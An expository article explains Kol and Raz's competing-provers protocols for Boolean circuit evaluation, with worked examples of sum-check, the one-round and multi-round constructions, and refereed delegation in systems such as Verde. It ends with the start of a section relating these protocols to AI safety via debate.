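# Kol and Raz's competing-provers protocols for circuit evaluation, and their bearing on AI debate

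## The problem and what Kol and Raz proved

A competing-provers protocol lets someone with little computing power decide which of two far more powerful parties, the provers, is right when they give opposite answers to the same question. Complexity theorists, who study how much time, memory and communication a computation needs, have worked on such protocols since the late 1980s. Kol and Raz's *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014) gives one for Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates and a standard model of computation. It lets the weaker party learn the output of a large circuit from a short exchange of messages, provided that one of the two provers is honest. AI safety researchers have since proposed a similar contest, called debate, for training and supervising AI systems.

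Suppose two accountants have gone through a company's books. One tells the owner that the company made a profit last year, and the other says it made a loss. She has no time to redo the accounts. She knows that one accountant is honest, but not which one, and she can question each of them in private. The problem is to find out who is right with as few questions and as short answers as possible.

### Competing provers before Kol and Raz

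Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced this problem to complexity theory in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (1990), which they had presented at a cryptography conference in 1988. They illustrated it with two lawyers who have studied a case in detail and describe it in conflicting ways to a judge who has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right, because then his client wins, and the other wants to fool her. The judge could take a vote if most of her advisers were honest, but a vote is useless with one honest lawyer and one dishonest one.

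Kol and Raz showed that a weak party, called the verifier, can often get the right answer from powerful parties, called provers, who disagree, if one of them is honest. The simplest case is a board game that ends after a reasonable number of moves, where the question is which side can force a win from a given position. The verifier asks two provers, and if they disagree, she makes them play. The prover who said that White wins supplies White's moves, the other supplies Black's, and she passes the moves between them. The honest prover has picked the winning side and plays it perfectly, so it wins. The verifier only needs to know the rules. With more than two provers, she can have any two who disagree play each other, discard the loser and repeat.

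Games of this kind are as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's length (bounded by some fixed power of it) and no limit on time, so the method covers the whole class. Feige and colleagues also showed that if the dishonest prover can hear the honest one's message before sending its own, a polynomial-time verifier can't go beyond PSPACE, even if she tosses coins in secret. They left open whether a private channel to each prover would help.

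Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that with private messages and polynomially many rounds, where a round is one set of questions and one set of replies, the verifier can settle every problem in EXP. EXP is the class of problems a computer can solve in time 2^p(n), where n is the length of the input and p is some polynomial. Complexity theorists believe it is larger than PSPACE. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had already shown that the verifier can settle no problem outside EXP this way. Feige and Kilian also proved that with a single round, the verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

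Gutoski (2010) recounts in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* that a verifier with a single untrusted prover can also decide every problem in PSPACE, but only through a long conversation. One question and one answer would not be enough unless the "polynomial hierarchy", a large part of complexity theory's accepted picture, collapsed. Adding an opposing prover thus reduces the long conversation to one round. Kol and Raz obtained the same kind of reduction for computations that are already feasible.

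### Circuits and the single-prover protocol

A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits x and passes it through layers of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, until a single output bit C(x) remains. Kol and Raz define the circuit's size s as its number of wires. Its depth d is the number of layers from input to output, which is roughly the time the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked at once. A very large circuit can have few layers. To check whether 1,024 bits are all 1, for example, a circuit can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 1,023 gates and 2,046 wires but only ten layers.

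Circuits matter in practice because of outsourced computing. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, describes a business that hands the processing of billions of transactions a day to a commercial cloud service. The service might drop transactions, run faulty code or cheat on purpose. The business wants some guarantee that each answer is correct, but redoing the computation would defeat the purpose of hiring the service.

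*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; conference version 2008) shows how a single prover can give that guarantee. The honest prover needs only time polynomial in s, whereas earlier protocols required more than polynomial time even when the underlying problem was easy. The verifier works through the circuit from the output towards the input. At each layer, a short exchange with the prover replaces the claim about that layer with a claim about the layer beneath it, until she reaches a claim about the input, which she can check herself.

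Each layer takes polylog(s) rounds, meaning some fixed power of the logarithm of s. This factor grows far more slowly than the circuit does. For a circuit with about a million wires, the logarithm is 20 (all logarithms here are to base 2). The conversation takes d · polylog(s) rounds and about as many bits. That is manageable for a shallow circuit, but a deep one requires thousands of messages back and forth, each of which has to wait for the one before.

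### The low-degree extension

Both protocols rely on encoding the input, a string of bits, as its low-degree extension. This is a polynomial that takes the values of the bits at certain points and is also defined everywhere else.

Two bits are enough to see how it works. Call them x₀ and x₁ and place them at the points 0 and 1. Exactly one straight line passes through both values:

x̃(z) = x₀ · (1 − z) + x₁ · z

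The formula gives x₀ at z = 0, where the second term vanishes, and x₁ at z = 1. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce the lines 0, z, 1 − z and 1. In a finite field, such as the numbers 0 to 6 with every result reduced modulo 7, we can also evaluate these lines at z = 5, which is outside the original grid. The four inputs then give the values 0, 5, 3 and 1. The value at this single point depends on both bits, whereas reading x₀ directly would reveal nothing about x₁.

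It also makes false claims about the input easy to detect. Suppose the input is 01 and a prover claims it is 10. The true line is z and the false one is 1 − z, and modulo 7 they meet only at z = 4, where both equal 4. A verifier who knows the true value at a random one of the seven points will therefore notice the difference with probability 6/7.

For longer inputs the line becomes a polynomial in several variables. Kol and Raz write the input bits on a grid with m coordinates, each running from 0 to h − 1, and fill any leftover places with 1s. The low-degree extension is the unique polynomial that agrees with the grid and has degree at most h − 1 in each of its m variables. They set h to log s, rounded up, take the smallest m for which the grid has at least s places, and work in the smallest field with at least 12mh³ elements. For a circuit with 2²⁰ wires, about a million, that gives h =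 20, m = 5 and a field of roughly 480,000 elements. The verifier reads one point of the extension, which has more than 10²⁸.

If she knows x, she can calculate the one value she needs in time n · polylog(n), where n is the length of x. This may be far less work than evaluating the circuit, so in the outsourcing case the assumption adds little to her work.

### The model and the theorem

In the model of Kol and Raz, the verifier knows the circuit C but not the input x. She can read the low-degree extension of x at one point, which she picks with her own coin tosses. Both provers know x. One argues that C(x) = 0 and the other that C(x) = 1. The verifier talks to each over a private channel, and the provers can't talk to each other. The communication complexity of the protocol is the maximum total number of bits the parties exchange in any run.

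The protocol assumes that for every circuit C and input x, at least one prover is honest, meaning that it follows the protocol. The verifier need not know which one. The other prover may use any strategy and has unlimited computing power. The verifier must output the correct C(x) with high probability against every such strategy.

"Follows the protocol" means that the honest prover sends every reply the protocol prescribes, so the guarantee doesn't cover a prover who argues for the true answer but makes a mistake in one reply. When both provers give the same answer, the verifier accepts it, relying entirely on the assumption that one of them is honest, so two provers who told the same lie would always fool her.

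Under these conditions Kol and Raz proved the following. Let C have size s and depth d. Then for every whole number r from 1 up to log d there is a protocol with r rounds and

d^(1/r) · polylog(s)

bits of communication, after which the verifier outputs C(x) with a probability of error of at most 1/log(s). The honest prover needs only time polynomial in s. So does the verifier, which may not sound like much of a saving, but for very regular circuits her time drops to about the same d^(1/r) · polylog(s).

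For a circuit of depth 4,096, the factor d^(1/r) is 4,096 with one round, 64 with two, 16 with three, and 2 with twelve, the most the theorem allows here. The first few rounds give most of the reduction. In general, about log d / log log s rounds are enough to bring the factor down to log s, and the total is then polylog(s), with no separate dependence on depth. For the million-wire circuit, three rounds are enough, since 16 is already below log s, which is about 20. These bounds only describe growth, though. The theorem doesn't specify the power hidden in polylog(s), so it doesn't give an actual number of bits.

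Kol and Raz posted *Competing Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* with the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity in 2011, and that version stated the theorem for every r. A conference version followed at ITCS (Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science) in 2013. *Theory of Computing* received the manuscript in September 2011 and published the final version, with r capped at log d, in August 2014. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum had independently found a similar one-round result.

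Here are the new bounds beside those for a single prover, with the error in both cases as Kol and Raz state it:

| | One prover (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Two competing provers (Kol and Raz) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | d · polylog(s) | r, from 1 to log d |
| Bits exchanged | d · polylog(s) | d^(1/r) · polylog(s) |
| Probability of error | at most 1/log(s) | at most 1/log(s) |
| Assumption about the provers | none | at least one follows the protocol |
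| What the verifier ends up with | the correct value, or a rejection | the correct value |

With r = 1, the two protocols exchange the same number of bits up to the polylog factor, but the second prover reduces the number of rounds from d · polylog(s) to one. The number of bits starts to fall only when the verifier allows a second round.

An error of 1/log(s) is not tiny, since it comes to one in twenty for the million-wire circuit. Kol and Raz note that Canetti and his co-authors offer a way to reduce the error in similar settings by running copies of the protocol in parallel.

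The last two rows of the table matter more than the error. A verifier with one prover can only accept or reject what it tells her. If the prover is honest, she always gets C(x). If it lies, she will most likely catch it, but she still won't know the answer. With two competing provers, catching one in a lie tells her that the other was right. This relies on one of them being honest, and the competing-provers theorem guarantees nothing if both cheat. A single prover who cheats can deny her the answer but will rarely get her to accept a false one.

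## The one-round protocol, step by step

The one-round protocol starts from the central step of Goldwasser and colleagues' single-prover protocol, which turns a claim about one layer of the circuit into a claim about the layer below. With one prover, this step takes many messages. Kol and Raz split it between two provers who can't see each other's questions, so the verifier can send all its questions at once.

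### From one layer to the layer below

Kol and Raz number the layers from 0, the output, to d, the input. They add gates that always output 1 until every layer has h^m gates, one for each place on the grid that holds the input bits. The values in each layer then form a string of bits on that grid, so each layer has its own low-degree extension. Vᵢ(w) is the value of the gate at place w in layer i, and Ṽᵢ is the extension of that layer. The verifier wants the value of Ṽ₀ at the output gate, which is C(x), but she can read only one value of the input's extension, Ṽ_d.

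Arithmetic connects the layers. If a and b are bits, then "a AND b" equals ab, and "a OR b" equals a + b − ab. Take a layer with an AND gate at place 0 and an OR gate at place 1, both of which read the bits a and b from the layer below. Its extension is the straight line through the two outputs:

Ṽᵢ(z) = (1 − z) · ab + z · (a + b − ab) = (1 − 2z) · ab + z · a + z · b

For any fixed z, this is a weighted sum of products of two values from the layer below. (A single a counts as a · 1, and the gates that always output 1 supply the 1.) The weights depend on z and on how the gates connect, but not on the input x. The same is true of every layer:

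Ṽᵢ(z) = Σ βᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₁)

The sum runs over all pairs of places w₀ and w₁ on the grid, with weights given by βᵢ. It has about 10¹³ terms for the million-wire circuit, so the verifier needs a prover to compute it and a quick way to check the result.

### Sum-check

The sum-check procedure reduces a claim about a large sum of polynomial values to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point, removing one variable at a time. Suppose the verifier, working modulo 101, wants the sum of g(t, u) = (t + 1)(u + 1) + 1 over the four cases in which t and u are each 0 or 1. The four values are 2, 3, 3 and 5, so the true sum is 13, but a dishonest prover claims it is 17.

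The verifier asks for the sum over u alone, as a polynomial in t. The true answer is g(t, 0) + g(t, 1) = 3t + 5. The prover can't send this polynomial, because the verifier would add its values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 5 and 8, and get 13 instead of the claimed 17. So it sends 7t + 5, whose values at those points, 5 and 12, add up to 17. The verifier then draws t at random from the 101 elements of the field. The true and false polynomials agree only at t = 0, so she misses the lie at this step with probability 1/101. If she draws t = 10, the prover must defend the value 75, when the true value is 35. She then removes u in the same way and calculates g at the resulting point herself.

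She also has to check the degree of each polynomial she receives. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) explains that the security proof relies on low-degree polynomials having few roots. Without a limit on the degree, the prover in the example could send a polynomial that equals 3t + 5 everywhere except at t = 0, where it equals 9. The sum would be 17, and a random test would catch the lie only once in 101 tries.

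To use sum-check on a layer of the circuit, the verifier needs terms that are also defined outside the grid. Kol and Raz therefore replace the weights and the gate values by low-degree polynomials that agree with them on the grid:

Φᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) = β̃ᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Ṽᵢ₊₁(w₁)

The sum over the grid is still Ṽᵢ(z). Since w₀ and w₁ have m coordinates each, there are 2m variables to remove, or ten for the million-wire circuit. At the end the verifier needs Φᵢ at a single random pair of points. She can calculate β̃ᵢ herself, because it depends only on the circuit, so she lacks only the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ at w₀ and w₁.

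The verifier now has two points instead of one. If she followed both, she would have four at the next layer and 2^d at the input. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this growth with the "2-to-1 trick", as Jin (2024) calls it in the lecture notes *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*. The prover sends the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ along the line through w₀ and w₁ as a polynomial in one variable. The verifier reads the values at w₀ and w₁ from this polynomial, then picks a random point on the line and continues with only that point. If the polynomial is false, it is very likely wrong at the random point too.

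### Why the questions must be private

With one prover, the verifier is protected because she draws each test point only after the prover has sent the polynomial. To finish in one round, she has to draw all her random points before she hears from any prover, and her questions depend on those points.

A prover who can work out the test point from the questions can pass the test with a false polynomial. Suppose the true polynomial is again 3t + 5, and the verifier knows from elsewhere that its value at t = 10 is 35. The reply 7t + 5 fails a test at that point because it gives 75. But a prover who knows that she will test t = 10 can send 4t − 5, which equals the true polynomial at t = 10 and nowhere else. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to −6, or 95 modulo 101, so the verifier would accept the polynomial and continue with 95 instead of 13.

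In sum-check, the point at which the verifier tests one polynomial is also part of her next question. A single prover who received all the questions at once would therefore see the test points. Kol and Raz, building on Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol for PSPACE, divide the information between two provers. P₁ claims that C(x) = 1, and P₀ claims that C(x) = 0. P₁ receives curves, and P₀ receives lines and points. Each line starts somewhere on one of the curves, but only the verifier knows where.

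### Curves, points and lines

A curve here is a rule that gives a point for every number t in the field, with each coordinate a polynomial in t. A line is a curve of degree 1. The verifier prepares her questions from the output layer down. At layer i she has a point zᵢ at which she needs Ṽᵢ, and 2m variables to remove. Suppose she has already fixed the first k − 1 of them, at values that together form the point aₖ₋₁. She then does the following:

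1. The partial sum at aₖ₋₁ is the total of h smaller partial sums, in which the k-th variable is fixed as well, at 0, 1 and so on up to h − 1. She draws a curve Cₖ of degree h that passes through the h corresponding points at t = 0, …, h − 1, and through one further point that she picks at random.
2. She picks a secret number γₖ outside the range 0 to h − 1. At Cₖ(γₖ) she starts a line Dₖ in a random direction, so that Dₖ(0) = Cₖ(γₖ).
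3. She picks a secret number δₖ other than 0. The point Dₖ(δₖ) becomes aₖ, and she goes on to the next variable.

After the last variable, a₂ₘ consists of the two points w₀ and w₁ in the layer below. To reduce them to one point, she draws a curve Zᵢ₊₁ of degree 2 that passes through w₀ at 0, through w₁ at 1 and through a random point at 2. She then picks a secret number ζᵢ₊₁ other than 0 and 1 and starts the next layer with the point zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ₊₁(ζᵢ₊₁).

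She repeats this down to the input and then sends each prover its whole set of questions. An honest prover returns the true polynomials along whatever it received:

| | P₁, who claims 1 | P₀, who claims 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | the curves Zᵢ and Cₖ | the points zᵢ and the lines Dₖ |
| Returns | Uᵢ, the values of Ṽᵢ along Zᵢ; Tₖ, the partial sums along Zᵢ and Cₖ | Qₖ, the partial sums at zᵢ along Dₖ |
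| Does not know | ζᵢ, the position of zᵢ on Zᵢ; γₖ, the position on Cₖ where the line starts | δₖ, the position on Dₖ from which the next curve continues |

The polynomials Tₖ have two variables. P₁ doesn't know which point on Zᵢ the verifier will use, so it has to answer for all of them, as well as for every point on Cₖ.

If P₁ could see P₀'s lines, it could look up where each one starts on its own curve and so find γₖ. P₁ would then be in the position of the prover who knew that t = 10. P₀ could find δₖ in the same way from P₁'s curves.

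The provers also receive questions about later variables and deeper layers, and the construction uses random choices to keep these from revealing the secret numbers too. Since Dₖ leaves the curve in a random direction, each point on Dₖ other than Dₖ(0) is uniformly random, whatever γₖ is. P₁'s later curves depend only on such a point, so P₁ learns nothing about γₖ from them. The random extra point on each curve hides δₖ from P₀ by the same argument.

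It also explains why Kol and Raz merge w₀ and w₁ with a curve of degree 2, while Goldwasser and colleagues use a line. P₀ receives the point zᵢ₊₁. If that point lay on the line through w₀ and w₁, P₀ could use it to narrow down w₀ and w₁, and therefore δ₂ₘ. The curve also passes through a random third point, which makes zᵢ₊₁ independent of both.

### Checking the replies

The verifier checks the replies in the opposite direction, from the input up. First she reads the input's extension at z_d, the only time she uses the input at all. Call the result v_d. At each layer i, from d − 1 up to 0, she already has vᵢ₊₁, the value of Ṽᵢ₊₁ at zᵢ₊₁, and makes these checks:

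1. Uᵢ₊₁, from P₁, must equal vᵢ₊₁ at ζᵢ₊₁. If it does, she takes Uᵢ₊₁(0) and Uᵢ₊₁(1) as the values of Ṽᵢ₊₁ at w₀ and w₁, and multiplies them by the weight β̃ᵢ to get Φᵢ at that pair.
2. Q₂ₘ, from P₀, must equal this product at δ₂ₘ.
3. T₂ₘ, from P₁, must equal Q₂ₘ(0) at ζᵢ and γ₂ₘ, since that is where the line starts on the curve.
4. Q₂ₘ₋₁, from P₀, must equal at δ₂ₘ₋₁ the sum of T₂ₘ(ζᵢ, t) over t = 0, …, h − 1.

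She repeats checks 3 and 4 for each variable in turn until she reaches Q₀, which has no variables left and is P₀'s value for Ṽᵢ(zᵢ). She takes this value as vᵢ and moves up a layer.

She stops at the first check that fails and believes the prover who did not send the failing polynomial. If check 1 or 3 fails, P₁ has lied and the answer is 0. If check 2 or 4 fails, P₀ has lied and the answer is 1. If nothing fails, she outputs v₀. A prover who argues for the wrong answer cannot win by sending only true polynomials, because v₀ is then C(x).

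Together, the provers send 4m + 2 polynomials per layer, or 22 for the million-wire circuit. Each polynomial takes polylog(s) bits, so the total is d · polylog(s) bits.

### How often a lie survives

A true polynomial always passes its check if all the polynomials before it were true. The verifier can go wrong only when a false polynomial passes. Φᵢ has degree at most 2(h − 1) in each of its 3m variables, and substituting curves of degree at most h multiplies the degree by at most h. So every polynomial in the replies has degree below 6mh², and a false single-variable polynomial can agree with the true one at fewer than 6mh² field elements.

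The field has at least 12mh³ elements. The verifier leaves out a few of them when she picks her secret numbers, and Kol and Raz allow for this generously by counting only half the field. The probability that a lie survives is then less than

6mh² / (½ · 12mh³) = 1/h

Since h is log s rounded up, 1/h is at most 1/log(s), the error in the theorem. For the million-wire circuit, a false polynomial can agree with the true one at fewer than 12,000 of roughly 480,000 field elements, or about one in 40, while the bound is one in 20. For polynomials in two variables, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the fraction of points at which two different polynomials can agree, and leads to the same 1/h.

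The verifier's error bound doesn't grow with the number of checks, because only the check on the first false polynomial matters. The polynomials before it are true and pass. If the first false one fails its check, the verifier stops there with the right answer, so she can go wrong only if that check misses the lie, which happens with probability at most 1/20. If the million-wire circuit had 4,096 layers, she would make about 90,000 checks, and a bound that added 1/20 for each would be useless.

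A liar gets only one attempt to get past a check, but if it succeeds, she will usually reach the wrong answer. In the example with 4t − 5, she would next compare the false sum, 95, with the honest prover's next polynomial. The two would very likely differ, and she would blame the honest prover.

In the proof that Jin gives for the single-prover protocol, the error adds up over all d layers. The verifier starts from the prover's claim about the output and compares it with the truth only when she reaches the input. At each layer, a false claim may turn into a true one by chance, and the prover can then answer truthfully from there on without being caught. To keep the total error small, the field has to grow with the depth. Kol and Raz's verifier starts from a true value at the input, and their field size depends only on s.

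### Where the proof needs an honest opponent

The verifier can infer whom to believe from a failed check only because one prover is honest. The error bound also relies on this assumption, though less obviously.

The bound of 1/h requires the test point γₖ to look random to P₁ even given that P₁ has just sent the first false polynomial. This condition implies that P₀'s earlier replies were true. Suppose P₀ were also dishonest, and lied whenever one of its lines started in a certain region. Then its not having lied yet would make some values of γₖ more likely than others, and P₁ could choose a false polynomial that is correct at those values. An honest P₀ answers every question truthfully, so the truth of its replies reveals nothing about γₖ. The same argument applies to the checks on P₀'s polynomials when P₁ is honest.

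The proof puts no limit on the dishonest prover's computing power. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012) also give a one-round protocol that holds against unlimited computing power, in *Two protocols for delegation of computation*. They point out that all the known one-round protocols with a single server and short messages were secure only against a server with limited power. Goldwasser and colleagues' one-round version, for example, depends on private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. Kol and Raz need no such cryptographic assumption, but they need two provers who can't communicate.

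## Fewer bits, a faster verifier, and the proposed uses

The one-round protocol covers every layer of the circuit, so its communication grows in proportion to the depth d. A verifier who can use more rounds can first find a short stretch of layers where the provers' claims about the computation diverge, and run the one-round protocol on that stretch alone. Similarly, the company owner could ask her two accountants for the balance at the end of each month, find a month where they agree on the opening balance but not the closing one, and go through the entries for that month only.

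### Searching for the disputed layers

To compare the provers at a layer i, the verifier uses questions she would also have sent in the one-round protocol. P₁ receives the curve Zᵢ and returns the polynomial Uᵢ. P₀ receives the point zᵢ and returns a single value. The verifier evaluates Uᵢ at the secret position ζᵢ, where the curve passes through zᵢ, and checks whether the result matches P₀'s value. As in the one-round protocol, P₁ must not see zᵢ.

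Kol and Raz use r − 1 rounds for the search. In each round, the verifier compares the provers at k = 2⌈d^(1/r)⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up, spaced almost evenly over the remaining range. She then picks two neighbouring layers of these such that the provers agree at the one nearer the input and disagree at the one nearer the output. Such a pair always exists because the provers agree at the input end of the range and disagree at the output end. Each round shrinks the range by a factor of at least k/2, so at most k layers are left after r − 1 rounds.

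The first search includes the input and output layers. If the provers agree on the output, the verifier accepts it. If they disagree at the input layer, she reads the input's extension at that point and believes the prover whose value is correct. When there is at least one search round, she uses the input only in this case.

In the last round, the verifier runs the one-round protocol on the remaining slice as if it were a whole circuit. Instead of reading a value from the input, she uses the value the provers agree on at the lower end, which must be correct because one of them is honest. If every check succeeds, she gets a value for the upper end and compares it with P₀'s value there. If the two match, P₀ was right and the output is 0. Otherwise, the output is 1.

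If a circuit has d = 4,096 and the protocol has three rounds, then d^(1/3) = 16 and k = 32. In the first round, the verifier compares the provers at layers 0, 132, 264 and so on up to 3,960, and at the input layer, 4,096. If they agree at layer 2,508 but disagree at 2,376, she compares them in the second round at the 32 layers 2,380, 2,384, …, 2,504. If they agree at 2,444 but disagree at 2,440, only four layers are left for the third round.

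If this circuit has about a million wires, the provers send 64 polynomials and 64 single values during the two searches, and 88 polynomials in the last round. With only one round, they would send about 90,000 polynomials.

The next table shows the effect of further rounds at the same depth. Its last column adds the layers in all the searches to the largest slice the proof allows for the last round.

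| Rounds r | Factor d^(1/r) | Layers compared per search, k | Layers involved in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | no search | 4,096 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 | 96 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 | 48 |

Going from six rounds to twelve halves the factor in the theorem but leaves the total at 48, because the verifier runs more searches. The theorem doesn't show this because polylog(s) absorbs the number of rounds, which is at most log d.

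### A faster verifier

The search reduces the number of bits, but the verifier may still need time polynomial in s to check the replies. In her checks, only the weight β̃ᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁) depends on how the gates connect. She multiplies two values from the layer below by this weight before testing P₀'s polynomial Q₂ₘ. Apart from computing the weight, she can do everything in polylog(s) time per layer without knowing the circuit.

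For an arbitrary circuit, calculating this weight may take time polynomial in s. Kol and Raz avoid the calculation for log-space uniform circuits, which are regular enough for a program to describe using memory logarithmic in s. Polynomial-size circuits of this kind can solve every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

For a log-space uniform circuit, a program can also compute β̃ᵢ with memory proportional to log s. The points zᵢ, w₀ and w₁ take about log s bits to write down, so the memory is polynomial in the length of the question. The calculation is therefore a small PSPACE problem, which two competing provers can settle with Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol. So the verifier can ask both provers for the weights. If they agree, the weights are correct, and if they disagree about one, she runs a competing-provers protocol on that weight alone to learn which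 prover is lying.

Done this way, the protocol takes two extra rounds, one to ask for the weights and one to settle a dispute. Kol and Raz fit both into round r. The verifier can't send zᵢ, w₀ and w₁ to both provers at the start of that round, because this would reveal the secret positions. Instead, each prover sends the weights for a whole set of points. P₁ already knows w₀ and w₁ and has the curve that passes through zᵢ, so it sends the weights for every point on that curve as one polynomial. P₀ knows zᵢ and has the line that contains w₀ and w₁, so it sends the weights along that line as another polynomial. The verifier evaluates each polynomial at the secret position and compares the results.

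The verifier doesn't yet know which weight the provers will dispute or what values they will claim, so she sends questions for every possible dispute and later uses only the replies about the one that occurs. There are k · polylog(s) possible disputes, so the bound on communication still holds.

Kol and Raz also replace Feige and Kilian's protocol, which might require more than polynomial time from the honest prover here, with their own one-round protocol, applied to a shallow circuit for the weight. The verifier prepares questions only for the layers she uses, since preparing them for all d layers would alone take too long. With these changes, her total time is d^(1/r) · polylog(s), plus n · polylog(n) if she has to compute the value of the input's extension herself. The bound on her error doubles to 2/log(s).

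### The cost for a small circuit

All these savings are asymptotic, and a circuit with 60,000 wires, or about 30,000 gates, is too small to show them. Its parameters are h = 16 and m = 4, so the field needs at least 12 · 4 · 16³ = 196,608 elements, more than three times the number of wires. The reply format allows a polynomial in one variable up to 6,144 coefficients of 18 bits each, or about 110,000 bits, and the provers send 18 polynomials per layer. A verifier who has the input would do better to evaluate the 30,000 gates herself.

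The method for saving the last two rounds is even less practical, and anyone who built the protocol would accept the two extra rounds instead. For each layer in the final slice, each prover would receive more than 7 quadrillion questions, one for every combination of three field elements.

The error bound for this circuit is about 6%, or twice that with the fast verifier. If the verifier runs the basic protocol five times in a row with fresh random choices and takes the majority answer, the error bound falls from about 6% to about 0.2%, but she needs five times as many rounds. The parallel repetition of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum is meant to avoid the extra rounds.

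### Delegation to competing clouds

Kol and Raz proposed two uses for their protocol. In the first, a customer gives the same computation to two cloud services and treats them as competing provers, which takes far less communication than having a single service prove its answer.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum call this arrangement refereed delegation. In addition to their one-round protocol, they designed one that works directly on the steps of a computer program. If two servers run the same program and report different outputs, both must begin some step in the same state, with the same contents of memory, but end it in different states. The servers send hashes, which are short fingerprints of their states, to the customer. She uses binary search to find that step and reruns only it.

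This protocol uses the same idea as the search through the circuit, with hashes in place of values at secret points. A server can easily compute a hash from a state it already has, whereas Kol and Raz's provers need the computation as a Boolean circuit and must calculate polynomials for its layers. But the hashes protect the customer only if a cheating server can't find two states with the same hash, which is a cryptographic assumption.

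Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) say in *Refereed Learning* that one of the protocols of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum is now in commercial use, citing Verde, Gensyn's system for checking outsourced machine-learning work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe the system as an adaptation of the search protocol. The referee finds the training step at which two providers diverge, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Recomputing this operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

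Verde also replaces the binary search with a wider one, in which the providers send fewer than 100 hashes at a time, because extra hashes add less overhead than extra rounds. Kol and Raz make the same trade-off when they compare the provers at k layers at once.

Unlike Boolean circuits, machine learning programs can give two honest providers different results. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different graphics chips add numbers in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every chip use the same order. On one type of chip it increased the running time of a language model with a billion parameters by about 60%, but it roughly quadrupled the training time of a smaller model. They estimate that the whole scheme, including the second run of the program, takes less than ten times as much computation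 as running the program once. The best cryptographic proofs from a single provider take at least 10,000 times as much.

When the paper appeared in February 2025, it listed several obstacles to practical use. Customers would need enough independent providers to make it likely that one is honest, and the providers would need payment for taking part in disputes. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company has since deployed Verde in Judge, a product in which AI models make judgements that outsiders can check. This supports the claim of commercial use, though the report comes from the company itself. The deployment uses an adaptation of the search protocol, so it is not evidence that anyone uses the one-round protocols.

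Blockchain systems also use the same search, and Arun and colleagues name Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism as examples. In these systems, computers outside the main blockchain process transactions, and the blockchain acts as referee if someone disputes a result.

### A possible route to circuit lower bounds

The second proposed use is in complexity theory, for proving circuit lower bounds. A circuit lower bound states that every circuit for some function must be large or deep. Such bounds are hard to prove because the proof has to rule out every small, shallow circuit. Kol and Raz's theorem offers an indirect method because it turns any such circuit into a short conversation. Proving that a function has no short conversation would therefore also prove that it has no small, shallow circuit.

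Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson had suggested the setting in 2009. Two players, Alice and Bob, each hold half of the input and want to compute a function f of the whole. Two provers know the entire input and argue for opposite answers. The measure of efficiency is the total number of bits the players and provers exchange.

The players can take the verifier's role because the low-degree extension is linear in the input bits, so each player can calculate a share of its value from their own bits. With one bit each, the extension is x₀ · (1 − z) + x₁ · z. Suppose Alice holds x₀ = 0, Bob holds x₁ = 1, and they need the value at z = 5, modulo 7. Alice's share is 0 and Bob's is 5. He sends her his share, and she adds the two. For longer inputs, Bob still sends only one field element, plus the bits they need to agree on the point. The rest of the protocol doesn't use the input, so the bound of d^(1/r)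 · polylog(s) bits also holds here.

The class NC contains the functions with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. These are, roughly, the problems that many parallel processors can solve very quickly. If f is in NC, the one-round protocol needs only polylog(n) bits. A proof that every one-round protocol for f needs more than polylog(n) bits would therefore show that f is not in NC. Aaronson and Wigderson had already shown that problems solvable with logarithmic memory have one-round protocols of this length, so the same lower bound would already have shown that f can't be solved with logarithmic memory. Showing that f is not in NC is a stronger conclusion, because NC contains all the problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

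A lower bound that held for more rounds would give a stronger result still. Every function with polynomial-size circuits, whatever their depth, has a protocol with polylog(n) bits and about log n / log log n rounds. Proving that some f needs more than polylog(n) bits in that many rounds would therefore show that f has no polynomial-size circuits.

Kol and Raz call the one-round condition "relatively simple" because it concerns the messages and not the circuits. But proving it for a particular f is at least as hard as proving that f is not in NC, and nobody appears to have done so since they proposed it in 2011. *BQP^cc is not contained in MA^cc* (2026) proves a lower bound for a weaker model, giving a specific function for which a single prover who sends one message can't keep the communication polylogarithmic. Two competing provers might still have a short protocol for that function, so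 the result doesn't show that the function is outside NC.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a matrix, has no algebraic circuits of polynomial size, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. OpenAI released a proof with a slightly weaker bound later the same day, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). These proofs don't show that the permanent is outside NC, because an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while a Boolean circuit can also work on the individual bits of a number.

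## What carries over to AI debate and what does not

People can train an AI system by judging its answers, but some answers are too complicated for a person to judge. For such cases, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two AI systems, each rewarded in training only for winning. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

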